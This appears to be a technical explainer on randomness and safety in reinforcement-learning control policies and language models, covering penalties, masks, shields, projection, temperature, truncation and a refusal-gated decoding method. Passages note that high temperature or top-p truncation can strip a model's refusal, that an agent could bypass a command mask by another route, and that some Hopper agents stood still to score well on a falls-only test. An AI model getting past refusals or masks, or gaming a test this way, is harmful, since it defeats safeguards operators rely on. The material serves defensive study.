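The proof works because raising the penalty can lower the soft value of an unsafe action without limit, while the values of safe actions stay above a fixed level. To see how large the penalty must be, suppose a safe action and a fatal one would have the same soft value without the penalty, and the penalty comes immediately. The policy is then exp(−penalty/alpha) times as likely to choose the fatal action as the safe one. For a ratio of one in a million, the penalty must be 13.8 times alpha, which is 1.4 points when alpha is 0.1, 13.8 points when it is 1 and 27.6 points when it is 2. If a team sets the penalty at 13.8 points and then doubles alpha from 1 to 2, the ratio rises to one in 1,000.

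Massiani and colleagues found the same pattern in their cliff world, where a high enough alpha outweighed any fixed penalty. A team that raises alpha to get a wider safety margin therefore has to raise the penalty too. Otherwise, the policy may keep further from the cliff on its most probable path but step off the cliff more often.

Delay also increases the penalty required. If a crash becomes unavoidable 50 steps before a car hits the wall, and the discount factor is 0.95, the agent's value estimate at that point includes only about 8% of the penalty, so the penalty must be 13 times as large to have the same effect as an immediate one. Designers can reduce this problem by applying the penalty when failure first becomes unavoidable, but they have to know when that is. A very large penalty can make training numerically unstable when a neural network estimates the values.

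The theorem assumes that actions have predictable outcomes, that there are finitely many states and actions, and that training finds the optimal policy. It also assumes that the designers have penalised every kind of failure. If they have not penalised deleting a shared file, for example, raising the penalties for other failures does nothing to stop it.

### Blocking actions at run time

Operators can make an action impossible by checking every choice before the system carries it out. The simplest method is masking, which sets the probability of each forbidden action to zero and rescales the rest. In the three-action example at T = 1, masking C raises the probability of A from 52% to 52.5% and of B from 47% to 47.5%, so the policy keeps almost all its variety.

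Masking also works when an action's learned value is badly wrong. Even if C has a learned value of 1.1, making it the policy's top choice, the mask keeps its probability at zero at every temperature. The training methods above can't do this, because they all rely on a reward or cost signal that reflects the harm. Refusal-gated decoding, covered in the section on language-model temperature, applies a related idea to text.

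But a mask can block only the actions its designers identified. If it blocks an agent's command for deleting a database, the agent might still overwrite the database with an empty file. Randomness makes such gaps more dangerous. If a policy has a 0.01% chance per step of using a harmful command that the mask missed, it has a 63% chance of using it within 10,000 steps. The mode policy would use the command only if it were the top choice at some step.

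A shield can also block an action that is harmless now but makes a later accident unavoidable. Yang and colleagues (2023) describe shields as computing unsafe behaviour in advance and masking the actions that lead to it, which requires some knowledge of how the environment responds. Massiani and colleagues use penalties instead because, they note, the actions that keep an agent safe indefinitely aren't known when it learns without a model.

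Suppose a car travels towards a wall at 20 metres per second, and its brakes slow it by 8 metres per second every second. It needs 25 metres to stop, so the shield allows the policy any action until the car is 25 metres from the wall, then applies the brakes. If the road is wet and the brakes are only half as effective, the car needs 50 metres. The shield still brakes at 25 metres, and the car hits the wall at about 14 metres per second. The shield's guarantee holds under its own model, but that model overestimates the braking on a wet road.

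Designers can assume the worst road conditions and start braking at 50 metres, but then the shield restricts the car needlessly on dry roads. *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* (2020) takes a similar approach when no model is available. Its method trains an estimate of the probability of failure that is deliberately too high, and uses it to decide which actions the agent may explore. Kim and colleagues describe this as rejection sampling, in which the agent discards a drawn action that looks unsafe and draws again. This gives a weaker guarantee than a shield, because a learned estimate can be wrong in situations the agent has rarely seen, even if it is cautious elsewhere.

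### Projection to the nearest safe action

For continuous actions such as steering angles, a common method is projection, which replaces an unsafe action with the nearest safe one. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) describes how projection moves all the probability that a random policy gave to unsafe actions onto the boundary of the safe set.

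For example, suppose steering values up to 0.3 are safe, and the policy draws from a bell curve with a mean of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.2. About 31% of its draws are above 0.3, and projection changes them all to 0.3. The policy still varies its actions within the safe range, but its most common action is the most extreme one allowed.

Actions at the limit are risky if the model of danger is slightly wrong. Suppose the true limit is 0.25 rather than 0.3. With projection, 40% of actions exceed the true limit, though by no more than 0.05. If the system instead redraws until the value is at most 0.3, only 13% do. The simplest remedy is a safety margin. Setting the limit at 0.2, for instance, would prevent all these violations under either method.

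During training, developers can treat projection as part of the environment, so that the agent chooses an action, projection corrects it, and the agent observes only the result. Or they can build projection into the policy, so that training accounts for how a change in the policy's choice would change the corrected action. Both approaches use the same model of danger and give the same guarantee, and Markgraf and colleagues prove that the best achievable return is also the same.

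Learning differs depending on whether projection is part of the environment or part of the policy. Projection sends many unsafe actions to the same safe one, so they all earn the same reward and the agent can't tell which of them was closer to being safe. Markgraf and colleagues call this action aliasing. For example, if steering values of 0.4 and 0.9 both become 0.3, an agent that chooses 0.9 gets no signal to steer less. Errors in the agent's value estimates may happen to give it some direction when projection is part of the environment, but when projection is part of the policy, the missing direction always affects the update.

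The experiments compared the two designs on balancing a pendulum, stabilising a quadrotor, navigating around obstacles and managing a building's energy use. With A2C, an algorithm that trains a stochastic policy, the two designs have identical training updates, and they gave the same returns in the experiments. With TD3, which trains a deterministic policy, the environment design did clearly better on three tasks and slightly worse on the pendulum. Some training runs with the policy design never converged.

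Penalising the distance between the chosen and the corrected action gives the agent the missing direction. With such remedies, at least one version of the policy design matched or beat the environment design on every task, but it took 3 to 12 times as long to compute. For a stochastic policy trained with A2C, there is no reason to spend the extra computing time. Markgraf and colleagues did not analyse soft actor-critic, so it remains open whether the equivalence holds for maximum-entropy training.

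In the environment design, the agent learns an unsafe policy that relies on the correction. If operators later remove the projection to save computing time, or it fails, the system will carry out actions it never had to learn to avoid. A penalty on corrections makes the policy less dependent on them, but it slightly reduced A2C's return on the navigation task. Operators should therefore log how often the projection changes an action. A high rate means the system's safety depends almost entirely on the projection and the model it uses.

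## Lowering the temperature of a trained control policy

Training at a high alpha, the weight on entropy, can teach a robot to keep further from danger, but the robot's random actions then use up part of that safety margin. Developers who want less randomness have three choices:

- lower alpha during training, which changes what the policy learns and also makes its actions less random
- train at a high alpha and deploy the mode policy
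- train at a high alpha and sample at a temperature T between 0 and 1, which leaves the learned values alone but draws the likelier actions more often

A policy usually draws continuous actions, such as motor torques, from a bell curve. A temperature of T multiplies the curve's variance by T, so a T of 0.25 halves its standard deviation.

Suppose a robot slips whenever its action errs to one side by more than its safety margin. Wind adds a random error with a standard deviation of 0.4, and sampling from the high-alpha policy adds another with a standard deviation of 0.3. The errors are independent, so their variances add, and the total standard deviation is 0.5. Suppose also that training at a low alpha cuts the standard deviation of the sampling error to 0.1 but shrinks the margin from 1.2 to 0.8, because the robot learns a shorter route closer to the edge.

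| Choice | Margin | Sampling error | Chance of a slip per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| High alpha, T = 1 | 1.2 | 0.3 | 0.8% |
| High alpha, T = 0.25 | 1.2 | 0.15 | 0.25% |
| High alpha, mode policy | 1.2 | 0 | 0.13% |
| Low alpha, T = 1 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 2.6% |

The low-alpha robot slips most often here, even though its actions vary less than those of either sampled high-alpha policy. With a margin of 1.2, it would have slipped only 0.18% of the time. The choice therefore depends on whether a high alpha produces a wider margin, and on how much that margin reduces performance.

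### Experiments on the learned margin

The most direct evidence comes from Massiani and colleagues' grid world, where squares beside the cliff are less attractive because they offer only three safe moves. This makes squares one step further from the cliff slightly less attractive too, and the effect spreads across the grid.

They also worked out the best policy for an agent rewarded only for entropy. From the left of the fenced grid, its most probable path leads to the top-left corner instead of the target, because the agent avoids the squares near the cliff. It does this even though it could act fully at random forever once it reached the target. At moderate values of alpha, the loss of one point per move still makes the agent head for the target. If alpha is too high and every route is risky, the mode policy may never finish its task.

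To test whether this distance from danger helps when something disturbs the agent, they trained soft actor-critic agents on two simulated machines. They trained 25 agents at each of ten fixed values of alpha from 0.1 to 1, with no outside noise. They then ran each agent's mode policy for 100 episodes at each of 11 noise levels, adding a random number to every action. At a noise level of 0.5, the number was equally likely to be anywhere between −0.5 and 0.5.

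The first machine was a pendulum that starts upright. The agent earned more the closer it held the pendulum to an angle of 40°, but lost 90 points if the pendulum fell past 90°. The motor is too weak to hold 40°. In the standard version of this simulator, holding an angle θ takes a torque of 5 sin θ and the motor supplies at most 2, so the limit is about 24°. The motor has 0.29 of torque in reserve at 20° and 1.56 at 5°, so a steady push of 0.5 would topple the pendulum at 20° but not at 5°. Agents with a higher alpha learned to hold the pendulum closer to upright.

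The second machine was Hopper, the one-legged robot, which earns points for moving forward and staying upright. The table shows how often the mode policies avoided failure. The highest noise level for each machine equals its largest possible action.

| Alpha | Pendulum, noise 1.0 | Pendulum, noise 1.6 | Pendulum, noise 2.0 | Hopper, no noise | Hopper, noise 0.5 | Hopper, noise 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
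| 0.1 | 16% | 0% | 0% | 93% | 31% | 0% |
| 0.3 | 100% | 53% | 8% | 100% | 30% | 6% |
| 0.5 | 100% | 92% | 42% | 100% | 54% | 14% |
| 0.8 | 100% | 98% | 63% | 100% | 92% | 42% |
| 1.0 | 100% | 92% | 61% | 89% | 83% | 48% |

For the pendulum, a small increase in alpha produced most of the improvement in success at moderate noise. At a noise level of 1.0, success rose from 16% with alpha at 0.1 to 96% with alpha at 0.2. Hopper needed a much higher alpha, and its results varied more between agents.

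The highest alpha wasn't always the safest. Without any disturbance, Hopper failed in 11% of episodes with alpha at 1, compared with almost none at 0.8. The standard deviation across agents was 29 percentage points, close to what you'd get if three of the 25 agents failed nearly every time and the rest hardly ever did. A company that deploys one trained agent therefore has to test that agent rather than rely on the average for its alpha.

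As alpha rose, the policies became safer, but both machines' returns without disturbances fell. The pendulum's reward is minus the squared distance from 40° (in radians), so over a 200-step episode, holding it at 20° loses about 24 points and holding it upright loses about 97. Hopper learned a smaller, slower gait. At high alpha, some Hopper agents stopped hopping and stood still, collecting the points for staying upright. Massiani and colleagues call this arguably the most robust behaviour, but a robot that never moves is useless for most jobs, even though it would score well on a test that recorded only falls.

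### What these experiments leave open

The evidence that the mode policy resists noise is empirical. Massiani and colleagues prove that the best safe policy collects at least as much entropy when alpha is higher, and that large enough penalties make the mode policy safe without disturbances. They don't prove that it withstands more noise, and leave a precise account of this to future work.

Such a proof would need extra conditions, because entropy depends on the agent's options and not on its distance from danger. If a square beside the cliff had ten extra buttons that all meant "wait", it would have 13 safe actions and a maximum entropy of ln 13 (2.56), compared with 1.39 on an ordinary square. A high alpha would draw the agent towards the edge. Random button presses would seldom be fatal there, but a gust of wind that pushed the agent one square sideways could be.

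The cause of the improvement is also uncertain. The pendulum and Hopper episodes ended when the agent failed, so a failing agent also lost all its future entropy rewards. With an average entropy of 1 per step, an alpha of 1 and the experiments' discount factor of 0.99, this loss could reach 100 points, more than the pendulum's penalty of 90. Massiani and colleagues point out that ending the episode acts as an additional penalty that grows with alpha. This gave high-alpha agents a stronger incentive to avoid failure, which may explain some of their caution.

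High-alpha agents also act more randomly during training, so they get more practice coping with their own slips, as the Sarsa agent does in cliff walking. Comparing them with an agent that has the same amount of action noise but no entropy bonus would show how much of the margin comes from that practice.

The noise was also of a mild kind, since it averaged zero and changed at every step, unlike a blocked route or a worn motor that always pulls to one side. The experiments ran only the mode policies under noise, so they don't show how the same agents would have done while sampling. The calculation at the start of this section suggests they would have done worse, because their own noise would have added to the disturbance.

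A success rate that rounds to 100% can include failures in up to 0.5% of episodes. Rates rounded this way are precise enough for comparing values of alpha, but far too coarse for deciding whether to approve a machine that will run thousands of times.

### Lowering alpha gradually

Developers often anneal alpha, starting training with a high value and gradually lowering it, so the agent explores widely at first and settles on high-scoring behaviour later. Massiani and colleagues advise against annealing when robustness to action noise matters.

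They reason that the margin depends on which policy is best for a particular alpha. When alpha falls, a route close to the danger becomes the best one again, and an agent that keeps learning will move towards it. They didn't train any annealed agents, but if training converges, an agent that finishes with alpha at 0.1 should behave like one that had 0.1 throughout. The pendulum agent should then survive a noise level of 1.0 in 16% of episodes instead of nearly all of them.

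Cooling the policy after training avoids this because the agent has stopped learning. But annealing is better when the high alpha taught the agent something harmful, as in Zhang and colleagues' toy problem. A developer can't tell from alpha alone whether the agent's detour is a useful margin or such an error. Both reduce reward, but only a useful margin reduces failures when something disturbs the agent.

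A team that wants both options can save a copy of the agent before lowering alpha, then compare the mode policies of the saved and final versions under disturbance. If it plans to deploy the mode, it should also choose among saved copies by the mode policy's score. Massiani and colleagues chose theirs by the training objective, which includes entropy, and the agent that scores best on that objective may not have the best mode policy.

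### Training with noise and switching it off

The theory of deterministic deployment is more developed for policies with a simpler kind of randomness, one deterministic rule plus noise. *Learning Optimal Deterministic Policies with Stochastic Policy Gradients* (2024) analyses deploying such policies with the noise removed, for tasks without constraints. It argues that stochastic policies typically don't meet the reliability, safety and traceability standards of real applications, and shows that the amount of training noise sets a trade-off between the number of samples needed and the performance of the deployed policy.

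*Learning Deterministic Policies with Policy Gradients in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Montenegro, Cesani and colleagues, 2025) extends the analysis to tasks with limits on average cost. In its model, the noise averages zero and has a mean squared size of at most dσ², where d is the number of dimensions and σ sets the noise level. Developers can add fresh noise to the action at every step, or add noise to the policy's parameters once, at the start of each run. With parameter noise, the agent explores by trying slightly different policies and acts deterministically within each run.

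Switching off the noise then changes the average return, and each average cost, by at most

L × σ × √d

where L measures how strongly the result responds to small changes in the actions or parameters. With L at 20, two action dimensions and σ at 0.1, the limit is 2.8 points. With σ at 1 it is 28. The change can go in either direction, so a policy that just meets a cost limit of 50 while noisy might cost 52.8 after a developer switches off the noise at 0.1. Training to a limit of 47.2 would rule that out, if the developer knew L.

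The size of d depends on whether the noise is added to the actions or to the policy's parameters. The simulated swimmer has two motors and observes eight numbers, so a policy that multiplies each observation by a weight for each motor has 16 parameters. The factor √d is then 1.4 for action noise and 4 for parameter noise. But for action noise, L grows with the length of the run, so action noise can still give the larger gap on long tasks.

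They prove that their algorithm approaches the best deterministic policy that meets the limits, apart from an error that depends on the noise. The proof requires several conditions:

- Small changes in the actions or parameters cause only small changes in return and cost.
- Training can't get stuck far from the best policy, because the return always slopes noticeably upwards there.
- A price for harm exists that balances return against cost, both for the noisy policies and for the deterministic ones.
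- The noise has a well-behaved distribution, such as a bell curve.

Many real tasks break at least one of these. The first fails near a cliff, where a tiny change in steering can decide whether the robot falls. The wall that trapped PPO in Zhang and colleagues' experiments suggests the second can fail too.

The guarantee also requires a lot of data. The number of samples needed grows as 1/σ², where σ is the noise level, so cutting the noise tenfold takes 100 times as much data. Halving the target error and shrinking the noise along with it takes 64 times as much data in the best case and 256 times as much in the worst. Montenegro and colleagues acknowledge that such low noise may be impractical.

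Another weakness of their error bound is that part of it does not shrink to zero under the settings they suggest. The algorithm keeps the penalty on harm from growing too large by using a regularization term, the square of the penalty times a small weight. The error bound contains the noise level divided by that weight, and they suggest shrinking both at the same rate, which leaves the ratio constant. For this part of the bound to reach zero, the noise would have to shrink faster than the weight.

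### The swimmer experiment

Montenegro and colleagues trained the swimmer with five noise variances from 0.01 to 1. Each setting had five training runs of 3,000 updates, with 100 episodes of 100 steps per update. The average cost per episode could not exceed 50. After training, they compared the noisy policy's return and cost with those of the same policy without noise.

The gap in cost between the noisy and the noise-free policy grew with the noise level. With action noise, the gap in return also grew. With parameter noise, the gap in return grew with the noise level only when the agent had learned to swim reasonably well, and high noise could stop it from learning. The best noise-free policy that met the limit came from an intermediate noise level.

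Their definition of cost helps to explain this result. Each motor accepts values from −1 to 1, and the cost of a step is the distance by which the chosen action exceeds that range. Noise alone can therefore cause cost. Consider a policy that wants both motors at their upper limit all the time. Without noise its cost is zero, and with action noise it has these average costs per episode:

| Noise variance | Average cost per episode |
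|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 7 |
| 0.1 | 23 |
| 0.5 | 50 |
| 1 | 71 |

An agent that trains with a variance of 1 has to keep its intended actions well inside the range to meet the limit of 50. It keeps this margin after the developers switch off the noise, although it no longer needs to. An agent that trains with a variance of 0.01 needs almost no margin, but it explores less and learns more slowly.

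This cost measure favours deterministic deployment because switching off the noise removes a cost the noise created. We should not expect the same benefit where the cost comes from, for example, driving through a crowded hall.

In the other experiments, switching off the noise did no harm and sometimes helped. In a grid world with walls, the results hardly changed. In a control problem with a cost on large actions, policies trained with action noise stayed consistently within the cost limit when run without it. In a simulated robot task, the noise-free policies violated the limit less than the noisy ones. In all these tasks, the policy varies around a single sensible behaviour.

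### Where deterministic deployment fails

Switching off the randomness is riskier when the policy chooses between different plans. Suppose a car can pass a fallen tree equally well by steering 0.5 to the left or 0.5 to the right. A policy that has learned both options draws from two narrow bell curves, centred on −0.5 and 0.5. Its mean action is zero, so software that always uses the mean drives the car into the tree.

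The mean and mode of a single bell curve are the same, so developers often use the mean as a shortcut, as Haarnoja and colleagues did with soft actor-critic. A single bell curve can't represent two separate options, and a large enough penalty for hitting the tree pushes it to one side. Using the mean becomes dangerous with policies that can have several peaks, such as mixtures of bell curves.

Taking the true mode avoids the tree, but it can still pick the worse option. Suppose the policy goes left 30% of the time, with a standard deviation of 0.02 in steering angle, and right 70% of the time, with a standard deviation of 0.1. The probability density peaks about twice as high on the left, so the mode policy always goes left. If the steering angles on the left vary less because the gap is narrow, the mode policy takes the route that a small disturbance is more likely to spoil. Developers can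 prevent this by first choosing the side with the higher total probability.

Sampling at every step doesn't solve the problem either. If the car moves 10 cm left or right by coin flip at each of ten steps, and must end up at least 60 cm to one side to clear the tree, it succeeds only 11% of the time. A policy that observes its position will usually stick with the side it started towards. If the policy doesn't observe its position, the system should pick a side at random once and keep to it until the car has passed the tree.

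Determinism also fails when different situations look the same to the policy. As in the example of the two identical rooms, the mode policy can repeat one useless move forever. If the system has no memory, operators can switch sampling on only when a separate program detects that observations keep repeating. This limits random actions to the moments when they might help, but operators have to make sure that no harmful action is available at those moments.

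An opponent can exploit a deterministic policy by watching it. Suppose a security robot can check only one of two doors each night, and it checks door A 60% of the time. An intruder who knows this picks door B and gets in 60% of the time. At T = 0.5 the robot checks door A 69% of the time, so the intruder gets in 69% of the time. The mode policy always checks door A, so the intruder always gets in. Lowering the temperature of a policy that faces an opponent makes it steadily easier to beat, even if its average score against ordinary visitors improves.

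The mode policy can also break a limit on average harm. In the two-route example, the limit allows the robot to take the more harmful route B 60% of the time but not always. This example violates the condition in Montenegro and colleagues' theorem that a balancing penalty exists. With the limit set at 1, the best permitted deterministic policy always takes route A, which leaves the whole limit unused. The penalty for harm would then have to be zero, but route B is better at a penalty of zero, so no penalty meets the condition. Montenegro and colleagues note that the earlier proof that a penalty can replace the limit without loss covers the set of all stochastic policies, so it gives no assurance when developers allow only deterministic ones.

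### Testing alpha, T and disturbance together

To choose between lowering alpha and lowering T, developers need an experiment that varies the training temperature, the sampling temperature and the disturbance, and records return and violations for every combination. None of the experiments above does this. Massiani and colleagues varied alpha and the disturbance but always ran the mode policy. Montenegro and colleagues varied the training noise and compared policies with and without that noise, but added no disturbance.

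A small version might have two values of alpha, three values of T (0, 0.25 and 1) and three levels of disturbance (none, the worst that the operators expect, and twice that), which makes 18 combinations. Training ten agents for each alpha and testing each agent 100 times at every setting of T and disturbance would take 20 training runs and 18,000 test runs. Every combination should use the same starting conditions and, as far as possible, the same sequence of disturbances.

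The disturbance used in a test has to match the operators' concern. Adding random noise to the motors tests whether the agent has a safety margin. Testing whether variety helps requires a blocked route, and testing whether the policy is predictable requires an opponent who has watched it. Each of these tests needs its own set of runs.

Here are made-up results for the most informative combinations:

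| Alpha | T | Return, undisturbed | Violations, undisturbed | Return, disturbed | Violations, disturbed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0 | 100 | 0% | 60 | 30% |
| Low | 1 | 98 | 1% | 58 | 32% |
| High | 0 | 90 | 0% | 85 | 3% |
| High | 1 | 80 | 2% | 72 | 9% |

Between the two mode policies, training with the high alpha lowers return by 10 points in undisturbed runs but cuts violations under disturbance from 30% to 3%. With alpha kept high, sampling actions instead of using the mode lowers return by another 10 points and triples violations under disturbance. Lowering alpha would remove the noise but also the protection against disturbances, so the team should keep the high alpha and deploy the mode policy.

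Other results would call for a different decision:

| Result | Likely cause | Response |
|---|---|---|
| High alpha lowers the mode policy's return but doesn't reduce its violations under disturbance | The agent learned an error, not a margin | Lower alpha |
| Violations rise with T, even without disturbance | Slips from sampling | Lower T |
| Under disturbance, sampling does better than the mode policy | Variety of routes, or escape from loops | Keep some sampling, or add memory |
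| Without disturbance, the mode policy has more violations than the sampled one | The most probable option is harmful, or the limit holds only on average | Don't lower T; retrain or block the action |
| Violations and return both fall close to their lowest possible values | The agent avoids the task, like the Hopper that stood still | Lower alpha, or reward progress more |

By the rule of three, 100 runs by one agent without a violation show only that its violation rate is below about 3%. The agent the team picks therefore needs its own, much longer test at the T it will use in deployment.

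The team can discard every combination whose upper bound on violations exceeds the operators' limit at the worst expected disturbance, then choose the remaining one with the highest return. If none remains, the team should first check whether more runs would lower the bounds. If the violation rates themselves are too high at every temperature, the system needs a mask, a shield or a different training method.

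## Lowering the temperature of a language model

Operators can make a language model less random by lowering its sampling temperature, by removing unlikely tokens before each draw, or by switching sampling off. Suppose an AI agent is tidying a folder, and the next token decides what it does with an old file. The table shows the model's probabilities at T = 1 and how other settings change them:

| Setting | archive | copy | move | delete |
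|---|---|---|---|---|
| T = 1 | 60% | 30% | 9% | 1% |
| T = 2 | 45% | 32% | 17% | 5.8% |
| T = 0.5 | 79% | 20% | 1.8% | 0.02% |
| T = 0 (greedy decoding) | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| T = 1 with top-p at 0.95 | 61% | 30% | 9% | 0% |
| T = 1 with min-p at 0.1 | 61% | 30% | 9% | 0% |

The last two rows are forms of truncation. Top-p sampling adds tokens from most to least likely until their combined probability is at least p. Here "archive" and "copy" total only 90%, which is less than p, so the sampler also keeps "move", drops "delete" and rescales the probabilities of the three remaining tokens. Min-p sampling keeps every token that has at least a set fraction of the top token's probability. Here the cutoff is a tenth of 60%, or 6%, so it keeps the same three tokens.

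Min-p and top-p differ when one token has most of the probability. If the probabilities are 90%, 4%, 4% and 2%, min-p at 0.1 keeps only the top token, while top-p at 0.95 keeps three.

Lowering the temperature makes "delete" rarer, but at T = 0.5 the agent still has an 89% chance of deleting at least one file over 10,000 such choices. With either truncation method, that chance is zero, and the agent keeps nearly all its variety among the other three options.

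Truncation matters even more at high temperatures, because a real vocabulary has a very long tail of unlikely tokens. Suppose that at T = 1 the best token has a probability of 95%, and 50,000 nonsensical tokens share the other 5% equally. At T = 2 without truncation, the sampler picks a nonsensical token 98% of the time.

The order of temperature scaling and top-p truncation can change the result. If the software applies T = 2 first, "archive", "copy" and "move" add up to 94%, so top-p at 0.95 keeps "delete". If it truncates first, it removes "delete" before the temperature can raise its probability. Software differs in which step it applies first, so operators need to check.

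Truncation also removes unlikely tokens whether or not they are harmful. If "delete" had a probability of 40%, both methods would keep it. If a model had a 96% chance of starting to comply with a dangerous request and a 4% chance of starting to refuse, top-p at 0.95 would remove the refusal. As with a mask, the agent might still destroy the file with another command.

### Why answers still vary at temperature zero

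Google Cloud's *Content generation parameters* describes answers to the same prompt at a temperature of zero as mostly deterministic, with a small amount of variation still possible, even though greedy decoding draws nothing at random.

The main cause is rounding. Computers store a model's numbers with a limited number of digits, in a format called floating point, so the result of a long sum depends on the order of the additions. With three digits, for example, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101.

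Servers process many users' requests together in batches, and the software may add numbers in a different order for different batch sizes. This changes the rounding, so a prompt's logits (the scores behind the token probabilities) can depend slightly on how busy the server is. The difference usually doesn't matter because the top token is well ahead. But when two tokens are almost tied, rounding can decide which scores higher, and the rest of the answer then continues from a different word.

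If rounding switched the top token once in every 1,000 tokens, 39% of 500-token answers would contain at least one switch, as would nearly every answer with 10,000 tokens of reasoning. Rounding is probably also why some refusals in Larsen's study changed between runs at temperature zero.

Batch-invariant inference removes this source of variation by adding the numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, though it is usually slower. The same prompt then gives the same answer under greedy decoding, as long as the hardware, software and model stay the same.

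Fixing the random seed doesn't guarantee the same answer each time, because the seed controls the random draws but not the rounding in the model's calculations. Google Cloud promises only a best effort to repeat an answer when the seed is fixed.

Even with batch-invariant inference, an agent's environment can vary between runs. If a web page loads a second later than last time, the agent receives a different screenshot, and therefore a different prompt. One test run per situation is enough for a fully deterministic policy, but an agent at temperature zero needs more unless its operators also control what it observes.

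### Temperature zero in a computer-use test

*On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe et al., 2026) tested whether switching off sampling makes agents more dependable on OSWorld, a benchmark of computer tasks that agents carry out by clicking and typing. An agent built on OpenAI's GPT-5 solved about 78% of the tasks at least once in ten attempts, but only about 36% in all ten.

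The main comparison used three smaller models, with three runs of each task per setting. One setting used ordinary sampling, and another used a temperature of zero with batch-invariant inference. In a third, the agent also wrote a plan once, from the instruction and the first screenshot, and followed it in every run.

| Model | Setting | Average success per run | Tasks solved in all three runs |
|---|---|---|---|
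| Qwen | Sampling | 32.9% | 22.2% |
| Qwen | Temperature zero | 29.3% | 16.6% |
| Qwen | Temperature zero, fixed plan | 31.3% | 21.9% |
| OpenCUA | Sampling | 22.6% | 12.5% |
| OpenCUA | Temperature zero | 25.9% | 18.0% |
| OpenCUA | Temperature zero, fixed plan | 26.2% | 18.8% |
| UI-TARS | Sampling | 25.3% | 15.2% |
| UI-TARS | Temperature zero | 29.0% | 20.5% |
| UI-TARS | Temperature zero, fixed plan | 26.4% | 16.9% |

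Setting the temperature to zero helped two models and hurt the third. Even where it helped, many tasks succeeded in some runs and failed in others. If the agent and the computer had behaved identically in every run, each task would have succeeded in all three runs or in none, and the two percentages in each row would be equal. The remaining gap of 8 to 13 points at temperature zero probably comes from small differences in what the agents saw on the screen and when.

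To check that these changes weren't due to chance, Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues used two tests that compare each task with itself. McNemar's test looks only at tasks that changed between "solved in all three runs" and "not solved in all three". If b tasks improved and c got worse, the statistic is

(b − c)²/(b + c)

and a value above about 3.84 is significant at the usual 5% level. For example, 50 improvements and 30 losses give 400/80 = 5, which is significant. With 100 improvements and 80 losses the net gain is the same, but the statistic is only 2.2, because so many tasks changed in both directions.

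McNemar's test ignores a task that goes from one success to two, but the Wilcoxon signed-rank test includes it. The Wilcoxon test ranks the changed tasks by the size of their change and adds up the ranks of those that improved. If three tasks change by +1, −1 and +2 successes, their ranks are 1.5, 1.5 and 3, and the ranks of the two improved tasks add up to 4.5 out of 6.

At temperature zero, Qwen had a net loss of 20 tasks out of about 360, while OpenCUA and UI-TARS had net gains of 20 and 19. All three changes were significant on at least one of the tests.

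The fixed plan undid nearly all of Qwen's loss and added slightly to OpenCUA's gain, but UI-TARS lost most of its improvement. The figures for UI-TARS with a fixed plan are not quite consistent, because the paper reports a significant net gain of 14 tasks, but a rise from 15.2% to 16.9% is only about six. A plan made before the agent starts work also can't account for what the agent finds later, so reusing the plan can repeat a mistake.

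Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues suggest that removing randomness makes agents less able to adapt to small changes, though their data don't show this directly. In their tests, cosmetic changes to the computer's environment cut the share of tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved in all three runs from 61.2% to 55.7%. But they ran these tests on different models that were still sampling, so the results don't show whether greedy agents would have coped worse.

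### Why clearer instructions helped more consistently

Some of the unreliability came from vague instructions. Suppose a user asks an agent to save a chart as a picture, without saying that they want a PNG file on the desktop. An agent that samples might save a PNG in one run and a JPEG in the next. At temperature zero it will tend to make the same choice every time, even if that choice is JPEG. Asking for a PNG on the desktop removes the problem at any temperature.

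The researchers rewrote the OSWorld instructions to make the conditions for success explicit. Separately, they let agents retry failed tasks up to five times. In one version of the retries the agent learned only that it had failed, and in the other a simulated user explained what was missing. These are the shares of tasks solved in all three runs:

| Model | Original instructions | Clearer instructions | Retries, told only of failure | Retries with explanation |
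|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 45.4% | 57.6% | 55.7% | 63.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 61.2% | 67.3% | 66.8% | 70.6% |
| Kimi 2.5 | 35.7% | 38.2% | 49.6% | 63.4% |

Clearer instructions raised the rate for all three models, although Kimi's gain was small. For GPT-5 and Claude, a single attempt with clear instructions did slightly better than up to five retries without an explanation.

These gains are probably larger than most deployers would get. The missing details came from the program that scores the tasks, and the simulated user also had access to the scoring. A company can tell its agent which file format it wants, but it seldom has a complete list of what counts as success. Retrying is also unsuitable for tasks such as sending payments. The temperature experiment used different models, so the two remedies were not compared directly.

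Once the instructions were clear, reusing experience from earlier runs had mixed effects. The researchers wrote a new plan for each task based on what had worked and what had failed, then refined it after further runs. GPT-5's rate rose from 57.6% to 65.1% and Kimi's from 38.2% to 42.4%, but Claude's fell from 67.3% to 66.2%.

All of these figures measure task success. OSWorld's success rate doesn't distinguish a failed run that did nothing from one that deleted the wrong file, so an operator worried about harm has to count harmful actions separately.

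### Switching off randomness only for refusals

Some uses of language models need variety. A writer may want ten different openings for a story, and these are easier to get at a high temperature. But a high temperature also flattens the probabilities in a way that makes a model more likely to answer a request it would normally refuse.

Howard, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal-Gated Decoding*, propose using greedy decoding for refusals and sampling for everything else. The method works as follows:

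1. The model reads the prompt, and the software stores the intermediate calculations so that it doesn't have to repeat them.
2. The model starts a trial answer with greedy decoding.
3. After each token, the software compares the trial answer with a list of known refusal openings. The word "I" could still become "I cannot help", so the trial continues. "Sure" matches nothing on the list.
4. If the trial answer stops matching, the software throws it away and samples a new answer from the original prompt at the high temperature.
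5. If it still matches when the answer is complete, the user receives the greedy refusal.

The decision to sample depends only on the prompt, and no part of the trial answer carries over into the final answer. Prompts that pass the check therefore get exactly the same distribution of answers as without the method. Most trials end after a few tokens, so the check adds little computation.

Howard and colleagues tested this on seven open models from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families, the largest with 27 billion parameters. They used 2,650 prompts from three safety benchmarks. About half were requests a model should refuse, and the rest were ones it should answer. Each model produced ten samples per prompt at temperatures of 1, 1.5 and 2.

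On prompts they refused under greedy decoding, the models still refused 91.9% of the time on average with ordinary sampling at T = 2. Gating raised this to 98.3% and added 2.2–4.3% to the median response time for prompts the models didn't refuse. Writing a full greedy answer first gave nearly the same protection but almost doubled the response time.

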